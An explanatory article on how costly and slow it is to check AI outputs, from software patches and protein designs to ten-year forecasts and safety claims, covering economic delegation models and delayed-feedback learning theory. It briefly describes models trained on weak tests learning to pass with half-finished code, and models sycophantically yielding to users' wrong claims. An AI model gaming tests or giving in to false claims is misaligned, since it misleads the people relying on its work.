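# Checking AI outputs when verification is costly or the true answer arrives late

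## What it costs to check an answer, and how long the truth takes to arrive

Some AI answers are easy to check. A computer can run a piece of code, or compare a sum with a known total, in under a second. Checking other answers takes laboratory work, weeks of an expert's time, or years of waiting. This matters for training because developers improve AI models by scoring their answers, and answers that nobody can score quickly and easily are poorly suited to training. It also matters for use because people act on many answers long before they learn which were wrong. Software patches, designed proteins, ten-year forecasts and claims that an AI model is safe differ widely in how much work and time they take to check.

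### Four outputs and who checks them

A software patch is a change to a program, such as a bug fix. An AI agent can write one in minutes, and the project's automated tests can check it with almost no effort. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the program, look for problems that the tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches by models from mid-2024 to late 2025, without telling them which patches came from an AI. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions.

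To design a protein, a model proposes a sequence of amino acids that should bind to a target, such as a protein on the surface of a virus. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models 24 hours and a computing budget of $10,000 to deliver 30 designs against a single target; other runs covered 14 targets at once in 48 hours. Two outside laboratories then made the proteins and measured them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets. According to Naughton's *How to Design Antibodies*, one of the laboratories charges $119 to $215 per design and returns results in a few weeks. The other advertises data in as few as 15 days (Twist Bioscience, *For AI/ML teams in drug discovery*). Naughton puts the price of generating a trial batch of 100 designs at about $10. A design can therefore cost about ten cents to produce, or over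 $300 if a model spends the whole $10,000 on searching and filtering, but the test costs the same either way.

Suppose a model gives a 10% probability that Norway will belong to the European Union at the end of 2036. Anyone will be able to check the outcome in under a minute, but not for ten years. If Norway is outside the Union then, that will be only weak evidence that 10% was a good estimate, because a forecaster who said 1% would have expected the same result. Telling a good forecaster from a bad one takes many forecasts.

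The safety claim is the hardest of the four to check. Anthropic issued a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, and METR (2026), which had seen an unredacted version, published an outside review on March 12. In May METR (2026) reviewed a related claim, that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research and development was low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that the models had by then reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Reviews have since grown larger. By October six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. One of the resulting assessments drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and staff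 interviews, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

All this effort tests the argument for the claim but does not measure the risk itself. A year without a catastrophe is about as likely if the yearly risk is one in a thousand as if it is one in a million. Mistakes in such claims can also go unnoticed for a long time. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters against dangerous biological content had not been working for contractors' traffic. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) puts the gap at eleven months. The same setting had turned off both blocking and logging, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon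 filters off*, so the ordinary records did not show the problem. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

### Terms

*Generation cost* is the money, computing and human time spent producing an answer. *Checking cost* is the money, computing and human time spent finding out whether the answer is right. It excludes idle waiting, which is part of *feedback latency*, the time between producing an answer and learning whether it was right. *Ground truth* is the fact or outcome that finally settles the question, and *resolution* is the moment when people learn it. A *proxy* is any quick measure used in place of the ground truth.

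| Output | Ground truth | Common proxies | Feedback latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Whether the change fixes the fault and keeps working in use | Automated tests, a maintainer's review | Seconds for the tests; open-ended for faults that show only in use |
| Designed protein | Whether it binds the target | Confidence scores from structure-prediction models | About two weeks to several weeks |
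| Ten-year forecast | Whether the event happened | An expert's opinion of the reasoning | Ten years |
| Safety claim | Whether the model does the harm in question | Test scores, staff surveys, outside reviews | Unknown; resolution may never come |

What counts as ground truth depends on the question. A laboratory can establish in weeks that a protein binds, but binding is only a proxy for whether the protein would make a good medicine. Answering that question requires clinical trials, which Naughton says account for most of the cost of developing a drug.

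### Expensive, slow and unreliable checks

Writers on AI often conflate several meanings of "hard to verify". *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader commented that tasks which are merely expensive to verify deserve their own category, because AI will probably take them over much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks.

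Cost and delay can easily vary independently. A forecast of tomorrow's rain takes a day to check, much longer than a test suite that runs in seconds, but looking out of the window is free. An audit by a team of specialists might take the same day and cost thousands of dollars.

A check can also be quick and easy to run but give wrong results. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of programming tasks whose solutions are marked automatically by hidden tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests required details that were not in the instructions, so they rejected working code. Others covered so little of the requested feature that they passed half-finished code. The best models' pass rate on the 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are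 sound, at least ten points of that 80.3% must come from broken ones. Finding the broken tasks took far more work than running the tests. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one, for a total of 1,430 human reviews in addition to the work of OpenAI's own AI agents and researchers.

Human and laboratory checks can also be wrong. METR mixed into its study 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. In the protein study, the two laboratories' results agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured.

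Expense, unreliability and delay need different remedies. A larger budget solves the problem of expense, and often unreliability too, since a second laboratory or a fifth reviewer can catch the others' mistakes. It helps much less with delay. Laboratories can test a thousand proteins in parallel in roughly the time they need for ten, but spending more doesn't shorten the wait for an outcome due at the end of 2036.

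### Why checkable tasks suit training

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and each attempt gets a numerical score called a *reward*. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats. Every attempt has to be checked, so the cost and delay of checking add up. Running tests on a hundred thousand patches is routine, but sending a hundred thousand proteins to the laboratory at Naughton's lowest price would cost $11.9 million and take weeks before the model could learn from the results. A model that learned only from the outcomes of ten-year forecasts would get one round of training per decade.

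The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), describes a suitable task as one that a model can practise by starting afresh, making a great many attempts, and receiving a reward for each automatically, without a human. Programming and mathematics with known answers fit this description, but research judgement does not. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* states the common view that even peer review often fails to show how much a research idea will matter, and that only time does.

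The reward is nearly always a proxy, and training makes a model better at whatever earns the reward. A model rewarded for passing tests learns to write working software if the tests are thorough. But if they resemble the weak ones in SWE-Bench Pro, some of the training teaches it to write half-finished code that passes.

### Wei's verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned the usefulness of checkable tasks into a general rule. The verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

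1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking any one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. The check can rank solutions from better to worse, beyond a bare pass or fail.

The conditions on speed and simultaneous checking concern latency and cost, and the fourth condition concerns reliability. People must first agree on what is good, because otherwise there is no ground truth to wait for. The patch does well on most of the conditions but less well on reliability. A laboratory can test the protein alongside a thousand others, but the test takes weeks too long to meet the speed condition. The safety claim fails the agreement condition whenever experts disagree about what would count as safe enough.

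Wei argues that the law holds because fast, accurate checks let a network take many training steps, each of which carries a lot of information. The main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. That evidence is lopsided because it includes many checkable tasks that AI went on to solve but few uncheckable ones for comparison. Wei half concedes this in remarking that a benchmark which fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. No measurement supports the word "proportional". The law is best read as a rule of thumb with a plausible mechanism.

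Wei's essay describes how work done in advance can make answers easier to check. A competition problem is tedious to mark by hand but trivial to mark with an answer key, and a good set of tests does the same for a program. Once somebody has prepared the key or the tests, every later check takes little effort. This works only if somebody can know the answer, or a sure sign of it, beforehand, so nobody can write an answer key for questions about what will happen in 2036.

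According to Wei, checking an answer is easier than producing it for some tasks but not for others. A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them. Some answers are much harder to check than to produce. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits a population.

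### Is checking easier than producing?

The belief that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one comes in good part from computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and P is the class that a computer can quickly solve. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are easier to check than to solve. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), objects that this supports a much weaker conclusion than people draw. A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so the comparison shows only that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy.

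Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever. Writing one is easy, since a program that just prints a single word halts. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. In the later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that most real problems fall outside NP, and gives buying a fridge as an example. Nobody knows how to write a formal test that only the best fridge for the buyer's long-term values would pass.

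Critics reply that a checker can reject a program that is too tangled to follow and ask for a plainer one or for supporting evidence. For example, it is easy to multiply two large primes but very hard to confirm, from the product alone, that it has exactly two prime factors. If the person who made the number also supplies the factors, most of the difficulty disappears. Computer-checked proofs take this idea furthest. The critics add that people delegate work successfully all the time, and that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it.

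Defenders of Wentworth's position answer that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to find every error. When an author is trying to hide an error, the reviewer has to search everywhere, because one good hiding place is enough. The critics respond that a second AI system could do the searching, because a security flaw that is hard to find is usually easy to confirm once someone points to it. This is a strong answer for flaws that somebody finds, but it does not show that no flaws remain, which is what a buyer of secure software or a reviewer of a safety report most wants to check.

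Wentworth's example shows that checking an answer isn't always easier than producing it, and that a method for judging every possible answer may not exist. The reply shows that a checker who is free to refuse answers can often manage without such a method, but will reject some correct ones. How useful this is depends on whether the producer can put a good answer into a form that somebody can check now. A programmer usually can, by splitting up a patch or adding tests, but a protein designer can't, because no explanation of a design replaces the measurement. A checker who refused everything that nobody can confirm today would also have to refuse all ten-year forecasts, including the accurate ones.

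## Scoring checking cost and delay against the cost of producing an answer

Anyone deciding whether to give work to an AI has to weigh what it saves against the labour, money and waiting needed to check its output. In 2026, researchers proposed several ways to do this. One puts a single price on labour and waiting, and the others mostly leave waiting out.

### A price that includes waiting

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* by Catalini, Hui and Wu, from February 2026, models an economy in which AI agents take over more and more work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can work autonomously across many kinds of task.) The model gives every task two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify follows this formula:

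cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback latency ÷ expert's experience

The latency ranges from milliseconds for an error a compiler catches to years for a venture capital investment. Experience is in the denominator because an experienced expert can often tell early how a slow task will turn out.

An employer gives a task to AI if automating it costs less than a human's wage. The employer can afford to check the result if verification costs less than the *verification budget*, the most that anyone would pay to check that task. Tasks that meet both conditions are safe to automate. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into the "runaway risk zone", where competition pushes firms to use AI anyway. The remaining tasks are still too expensive to automate.

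Catalini and colleagues then define a *measurability gap*, which is the share of all tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If agents can do 80% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points. The gap can be zero even when nobody checks any of the agents' work, because the two shares need not overlap. This would happen if agents could do half of all tasks and people could afford to check only the other half. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the real danger lies in the tasks that agents do and nobody can affordably check. They still use the gap as a stand-in for the share of such tasks, because the two measures agree once agents can do nearly everything.

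The formula for the cost to verify works when an expert is busy for the whole of the latency. If an audit takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, and experience is set to 1, the formula correctly gives $4,000. But it overstates the cost when most of the latency is spent waiting. At the same wage and experience, it gives $2,400 for checking tomorrow's rain forecast, which only requires looking out of the window. For the forecast about Norway, it gives almost $8.8 million for less than a minute of work in 2036. Setting experience to 10 lowers that to about $880,000, which is still far too high.

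The authors anticipate the objection and argue that an expert who vouches for an answer is liable for as long as an error could stay undetected, so the fee pays mainly for bearing that risk. They grant that active review may take little time. Catalini calls this business "liability as a service" in Murray's article *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* and predicts that firms able to underwrite AI's work will profit from it.

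This defence fits errors that do more damage the longer they stay hidden, such as a security hole in a patch. But an insurer would price a risk by the chance of an error and the size of the loss, and the formula includes neither. For example, the same expert might make two ten-year forecasts, one that a government relies on to build a dam and one that nobody acts on. The formula gives both the same cost to verify, although the second creates no liability.

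Combining labour and waiting into one cost is also misleading about what money can do. In the model, a task becomes verifiable when the budget exceeds the cost. With a budget of $9 million, the Norway forecast would count as verifiable, but nobody could learn the answer any sooner. The money could usefully compensate people who had relied on a wrong forecast, but compensation is different from checking.

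The effect of experience is unsettled too. In the core model the wage is fixed, so more experienced experts check more cheaply. In an extension, wages rise faster than experience, so the most experienced experts cost more per check. Which version is right depends on how fast wages actually rise with experience, which the authors do not estimate. They have not calibrated the model on data. They take the wage, the budget and the growth of computing as given, and their curves are illustrations. The prediction that the gap will widen follows largely from their assumptions that computing keeps lowering the cost of automation while scarce human experience limits checking. The four kinds of task are a helpful way to sort work, but an employer can't use the model to work out what a particular check will cost.

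### How thoroughly to check

In March 2026 Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, looked at labour alone. In their model a worker decides whether to give a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort catches fewer than the last. Each extra bit also costs more, because deep checking means redoing calculations or consulting a specialist. A worker who finds an error does the task again by hand. For a task that the worker delegates, this gives:

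chance of success = AI's success rate + AI's failure rate × share of errors caught × worker's own success rate

cost = running the AI + checking + AI's failure rate × share of errors caught × cost of doing the task by hand

In the model, the worker's best choice is always one of three: do the task by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check. This is because the benefit of delegating is proportional to how much the worker delegates, so if delegating a little helps, delegating everything helps more. As a result, a small difference in checking skill can change which choice is best.

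A worker usually loses less from a bad result than the employer does, so the worker can sensibly delegate to an AI when the employer would prefer otherwise. A better AI can therefore make some people's work worse. Someone who does good work by hand but checks poorly may start delegating after the AI improves only moderately.

To illustrate how the model could use real data, Huang and colleagues took one clinician's diagnoses from a study of chest X-rays and calculated that the clinician had caught about 9% of the AI's errors. They do not claim that this validates the model. The success rates correspond to 14 correct diagnoses out of 38 for the AI alone and 15 for the clinician using the AI, so the 9% figure depends on a single case. The clinician working alone got 17 right.

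The model doesn't include delay. The worker checks once and immediately learns whatever the check can reveal. The model could represent a ten-year forecast only as a task on which even great effort catches few errors. The worker would then choose between using an AI forecast unchecked and making one by hand, but the handmade forecast would be just as hard to check.

### What a checker has to do

Both models treat checking as a single activity. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, May 2026) breaks the checking of a scientific paper into parts. A reader must find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, and work out which assumptions the argument needs, including unstated ones. The reader must then check whether the evidence supports the claims, judge whether the methods suit the question, and keep track of limitations and contradictions.

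Most of this work goes into checking validity, meaning whether the evidence supports the claims. Reviewers can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty and importance from the abstract and a figure. Validity takes longer to check because authors leave much of their argument's structure out of the prose, and every reader has to rebuild it.

Each new reader also has to repeat the checking. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, linking every claim to its evidence and assumptions. If a blueprint took an author three hours and the paper had ten careful readers, it would have to save each reader 18 minutes to make up for the author's time. Ma's paper argues for this policy without testing it, and nobody has measured whether blueprints save that much. The list also covers only what a reader can do with the paper in hand, and leaves out repeating the experiment, which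 often takes more effort.

Checking cost also depends on exactly which claim someone wants to check. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, built this idea into a benchmark in October 2026. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to give in when a user insists on a wrong answer. Some of their questions were logic puzzles, in which a list of clues determines, for example, who owns which pet. The user might insist that the Dane owns the dog. The authors define the cost of checking such a claim as:

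C_verify(claim | puzzle) ≈ min_k

min_k is the smallest number of clues that together contradict the claim. If one clue states that the Swede owns the dog, that clue alone refutes a claim that someone else does, so min_k is 1. Refuting a different wrong claim about the same puzzle might require combining twelve clues. With extended reasoning switched off, eight models adopted the wrong answer 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough to refute it, and 48.0% of the time when it took 12 or 16. The comparison is fair because it pairs easy and hard questions about the same puzzles.

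The formula is limited as a general measure of checking effort because it counts the clues in the shortest refutation but ignores the search for them, which may be most of the work. It also applies only to false claims, and confirming a true one can take a different amount of effort. Finally, it describes the burden on a model rather than a person, and that burden depends on who does the checking. When Yang and colleagues gave two of the models as much reasoning as possible, neither gave in on any reasoning question, although the clue counts had not changed.

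Checking that a patch passes its tests takes seconds, but checking that it opens no security hole may take days. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes two reasons why software can pass its checks and still be wrong. The written requirements may leave out something that people wanted, which takes human judgement to address, or the test environment may differ from the real world, which takes realistic and often expensive trials. A figure for the cost of checking a patch is therefore of little use unless it specifies which claim about the patch is being checked.

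### When delegating saves time

For tasks that someone can check promptly, a simple calculation shows whether delegating is worthwhile. Suppose a task takes H hours by hand. Giving it to an AI takes P hours of prompting and V hours of checking. The AI succeeds with probability q, and if it fails, the person does the whole task by hand. Delegating saves time on average if

P + V + (1 − q) × H < H

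Subtracting (1 − q) × H from both sides gives P + V < q × H. Prompting and checking have to take less time than the AI can be expected to save.

Suppose a task takes a person 8 hours, and an AI given 0.1 hours of prompting succeeds 70% of the time. If checking takes 2 hours and the person does the task whenever the AI fails, delegating takes 0.1 + 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.5 hours on average, a saving of 3.5 hours. If checking takes 6 hours, the average rises to 8.5 hours, so working alone is faster. Delegating breaks even when the check takes 5.5 hours. A better AI cannot fully make up for a slow check, since even an AI that never failed would save only 1.9 hours with a 6-hour check.

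Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used the same rule in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, but counted the AI's running time instead of prompting time. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* applies the rule to a 7-hour task with a 72% success rate and a 1-hour check, and reports an average saving of 3 hours. With those figures, the rule gives 4 hours minus the prompting time. A saving of about 3 hours would fit a checking time of 109 minutes, the average GDPval's experts took to judge a piece of work, so an error of less than an hour in the checking time can change the saving from 4 hours to about 3.

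After a failure, the person can also ask the AI to try again. If every attempt has the same chance of success, reaching a good result takes (P + V) ÷ q hours on average. With the 2-hour check that is 3 hours, compared with 4.5 hours for a single try, but with the 6-hour check it is 8.7 hours. The assumption of equal chances is questionable, because a model that fails a task once may well fail it again, though the person may write a better prompt the second time.

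The rule also assumes that the person would have done the task correctly, that a failed draft contains nothing worth keeping, and that only hours of work count. If a laboratory test takes four weeks, every failure delays the project by four weeks, which the rule leaves out. Most importantly, the rule assumes that the check rejects every bad answer and accepts every good one.

### When the check misses errors

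Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, drops the assumption of a perfect check. Lijo keeps time and errors separate and asks how costly a missed error would have to be for delegating to stop paying:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

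The same method works for the 8-hour task. Suppose the 2-hour check catches 80% of the AI's bad drafts. The person now redoes 24% of tasks, compared with 30% before, so the average time falls from 4.5 hours to about 4. The worse check seems to save time, but only because bad work gets through in 6% of cases and nobody redoes it. If work by hand would have contained no errors, the best option depends on how much a bad result costs:

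| Approach | Average hours per task | Bad results delivered | Best if a bad result costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate without checking | 0.1 | 30% | Under about 16 hours |
| Delegate and check for 2 hours | 4.0 | 6% | About 16 to 66 hours |
| Work by hand | 8 | None (assumed) | Over about 66 hours |

These are the three choices in the model by Huang and colleagues, and the best one here depends on how much harm a bad result does. The middle option would be less attractive if the check also rejected good drafts. If the person rejected 10% of the good drafts, redoing them would add more than half an hour per task.

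To use such a table, people need to know how often the AI fails. Lijo calculates the failure rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile. If it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 minutes to repair it and 600 minutes to deal with one that slips through, the threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that an AI is below that threshold, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. A software company could do this within weeks. For questions whose answers take ten years to arrive, the 352 results would come in 2036, when the AI they describe would be ten years old.

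The share of errors that a check misses can also depend on how common the checker believes errors are. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short financial briefs by another AI, 30% of which contained a planted wrong figure. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it mostly skipped the checking, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so errors got through because it skipped checks. The experiment used only 40 briefs per condition and one reviewer model, which had been given explicit costs for checking and for errors. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a check's miss rate as fixed, especially when the AI being checked has a good reputation.

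### A profile for each claim

No single formula covers the labour, money, waiting and errors involved in all four examples. A more practical approach is to state the claim precisely and record six things about checking it:

- hours of expert work;
- money, apart from the experts' pay;
- time to the first informative signal, meaning the first evidence that should noticeably change someone's confidence in the answer;
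- time to resolution;
- the share of such cases that ever resolve;
- the error rate of the check.

The table gives this profile for one patch, one protein design, one forecast and one safety claim. Entries marked "est." are rough estimates not based on direct measurement.

| | Patch: "it fixes the fault and breaks nothing else" | Protein: "it binds the target" | Forecast: "Norway will be in the EU at the end of 2036" | Safety claim: "the catastrophic risk from this model is low" |
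|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | 0.5–2 (est.) | Under 0.5 in a large batch (est.) | Under 0.02 | 500–5,000 (est.) |
| Other money | Under $1 (est.) | $119–$215 | None | $10,000 or more (est.) |
| First informative signal | Seconds to minutes, from tests | Minutes, from a structure-prediction score (est.) | 1–5 years, from a membership application or its absence (est.) | About a month, from an outside review |
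| Time to resolution | Months of use (est.) | About two weeks to several weeks | Ten years | Unknown, perhaps never |
| Share that ever resolve | 80–95% (est.) | Over 95% (est.) | Over 95% (est.) | Under 5% (est.) |
| Error rate of the check | Maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass tests | About 6% (est.) | Under 1% (est.) | Unknown |

The 6% error rate for the protein is estimated from how often the two laboratories disagreed, which was on 11% of the designs they both measured. If each laboratory makes mistakes independently and equally often, an error rate of about 6% would produce that much disagreement. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the true rate is higher.

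Some of the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of five, but the differences between the columns are much larger. Checking the safety claim takes at least 25,000 times as many expert hours as the forecast, which is the easiest of the four to check but takes ten years to resolve. Time to resolution also affects how many outstanding answers pile up.

The profile depends on which claim is being checked. The forecast column describes checking whether Norway is in the EU, not whether 10% was a good probability to give, which takes much longer to check. Few safety claims resolve because, as noted earlier, years without a catastrophe do little to settle them.

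### Why one ratio misleads

The ratio of checking cost to generation cost can mislead when used alone, since a rise may mean only that generation has become cheaper. In the protein example, the cheapest laboratory test costs $119. That is 1,190 times the cost of a ten-cent design, but only about 0.36 times the cost of a design that took $333 of searching.

A ratio of human working time to AI running time is no better. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older model, produced work 327 times as fast as human experts, while GPT-5 was 90 times as fast. When the calculation included the time experts needed to review the work and redo the failures, their speed was 0.87 times normal with GPT-4o and 1.12 times normal with GPT-5.

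The ratio can also rank tasks in the wrong order. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a run in which an AI system improved its own instructions. Producing the improvement took about 15,000 tokens (the chunks of text that language models process) and testing it took about 45 million, a ratio of 3,000 to 1, yet the whole cycle took 14 minutes. For the Norway forecast, producing the answer and checking it against the outcome each take about a minute of work, so the ratio is close to 1, but the outcome takes ten years to arrive.

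Making answers easier to produce affects the total amount of checking. Ma argues that the effort of writing a scientific paper used to deter careless authors, and that AI has weakened this filter. If a journal receives three times as many papers, its reviewers have three times as much work, even if each paper takes no longer to check. An editor can see this more clearly by multiplying the checking hours per paper by the number of papers than by looking at the ratio of checking effort to writing effort.

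A ratio also doesn't show whether spending more money would shorten the delay. An audit that needs 1,000 expert hours would take one person 25 weeks, but ten people could finish it in two and a half weeks if they could divide the work cleanly. For the Norway forecast, money can at best buy an earlier signal, such as a survey of voters, which has its own error rate.

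## What theory proves about learning from late or scarce answers

An AI model that learns from its results has to keep answering new questions while it waits for the true answers to old ones. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied this problem for more than twenty years, mostly for advertising and recommendation systems. They have proved how much delays can worsen a learner's performance, how to account for answers that have not arrived, and how much can be learned from a few true answers when proxy scores are plentiful.

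### What waiting costs a learner

In *online learning*, a learner makes one prediction per round and incurs a loss that depends on how wrong the prediction was. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If a forecaster chooses each month which of ten economic models to follow, the regret is how much worse the forecaster does than someone who followed the best of the ten throughout. For many problems, a good algorithm can guarantee that regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, here and in the figures below, regret is then at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

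This guarantee assumes that each result arrives before the next prediction. Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, showed what to do when every result is late by the same number of rounds. The method runs several copies of an ordinary learner in rotation. If the delay is 99 rounds, there are 100 copies. The first copy predicts in rounds 1, 101, 201 and so on, the second in rounds 2, 102, 202, and so on. By the time a copy's turn comes round again, its previous result has arrived, so no copy ever has to predict without it. If f(n) is the ordinary learner's guarantee over n rounds, the copies together guarantee:

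regret with delay ≤ (delay + 1) × f(n ÷ (delay + 1))

Over 10,000 rounds, each copy makes 100 predictions and has a regret of at most √100 = 10. The regrets of the 100 copies add up to at most 1,000, ten times the bound without delay. Bringing the bound on average regret back down to 0.01 per round would take a million rounds.

In the worst case, no method does better than these copies, even though they share nothing with each other. Suppose the world changes only once every 100 rounds. Each result then arrives just too late to be useful, so the 10,000 rounds offer only 100 real chances to learn, each with 100 times the stakes. This argument works if every result reveals how all the options would have done. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) points out that it fails if the learner sees only the result of the option it chose.

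Joulani and colleagues also extended the method to irregular delays. For each prediction, their algorithm uses any copy that has no result outstanding, and creates a new copy if there is none. The number of copies, which replaces "delay + 1" in the formula, is therefore one more than the largest number of answers outstanding at any time. If delays are random, do not depend on each other or on the predictions, and average 99 rounds, the bound for 10,000 rounds is about 1,340, even if a few results take far longer.

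So the theory measures delay by the number of outstanding answers rather than in days. Someone who makes one ten-year forecast a year never has more than about ten outstanding. A model that makes a thousand such forecasts a day will have about 3.65 million outstanding before it learns the first result.

### Stable and changing worlds

Delay does much less harm if every round's outcome comes from the same probability distribution. A result from 100 rounds ago is then as informative as a fresh one, and Joulani and colleagues proved that delay adds to regret instead of multiplying it. *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (Shamir and Szlak, 2017) compares regret over n rounds, which is about √n + delay with a fixed distribution and √(delay × n) in the worst case. With 10,000 rounds and a delay of 99, that is 199 against roughly 1,000. With a million rounds it is 1,099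 against almost 10,000, so delay eventually hardly matters if the distribution stays fixed.

Shamir and Szlak also studied an intermediate case, in which the learner shuffles its tasks within a limited window before starting. With a delay of 99, shuffling within windows of 1,000 rounds lowers the bound from about 1,000 to about 330. Windows shorter than a third of the delay don't help. A laboratory could shuffle a long backlog of protein designs, but a forecaster can't change the order of events.

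If the world changes, regret as defined so far becomes a lenient standard, because perhaps no fixed strategy would have done well. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*, instead compare the learner with a strategy that may move over time. They add up how far it moves, which they call the path length, and obtain a bound of

√(delay × n × (path length + 1))

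Over 10,000 rounds with a delay of 100 rounds, the bound is 1,000 if the best strategy never moves and 2,000 if it moves three units in total. If it moves 99 units, the bound is 10,000, or an average of one unit of loss per round. Any method would meet that bound if the loss in each round can't exceed one unit.

Delay and change therefore make each other worse. A model that learns from the results of ten-year forecasts learns what worked a decade ago. That is still useful if the world has barely changed in the relevant respects, but the theorems cannot establish whether it has changed.

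### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

For a constant delay, Weinberger and Ordentlich's worst-case bound is already the best possible, so recent progress has been on irregular delays and easier kinds of loss.

Suppose the first 100 results all arrive together at the end of round 100, and the remaining 9,900 arrive immediately. The learner needed 100 copies at one point, so the bound by Joulani and colleagues is still 1,000. *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) proves a better bound for a simple variant of the method, which numbers the copies and always uses the lowest-numbered free one. That bound is about 290 in this example. The paper also proves that every scheme based on separate copies falls short of the best possible rate for some patterns of delay. Its alternative is a single learner that keeps each new prediction close to several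 earlier ones, including those whose results have just arrived. This learner achieves the best possible rate, which is about 122 in the example.

*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) gives a general way to adapt learners designed for immediate feedback to delayed feedback, without knowing the delays in advance. One addition lets the learner stop waiting for a few extremely late results. If ten results each take 5,000 rounds and all others are immediate, the part of the bound due to delay falls from about 224 to 10. This works because the theorem limits how much any one round can matter, so a company whose rare late results are disasters could not safely ignore them.

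The effect of delay also depends on the shape of the loss. With squared error, the loss grows disproportionately as mistakes get larger. For losses that curve in this way, *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and Zhang, 2025) proves that the extra loss from delay need grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With a delay of 99 rounds and a million rounds in total, that extra loss is about 1,400 instead of almost 10,000.

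### Counting answers that have not arrived

A learner in these theorems can set aside a missing answer until it arrives, but someone who needs an estimate today has to decide what to infer from the fact that it hasn't arrived.

Suppose that 30% of research projects eventually succeed, and that successes take two years on average to appear, with exponentially distributed delays. Under this distribution, a success still to come is equally likely to appear in the next month however long people have already waited. After one year, 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%, of the successes have appeared, so counting all other projects as failures gives an estimated success rate of about 12%. The estimate rises to 23% after three years and 28% after five.

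This also distorts comparisons between models. If an older AI model proposed its projects three years ago and a newer one proposed equally good projects last year, the older model will seem about twice as good. When outputs count as good until a fault appears, the delay instead makes a model look better than it is. If 30% of a model's software patches contain a fault, and faults take two years on average to show, only 12% will look faulty after a year.

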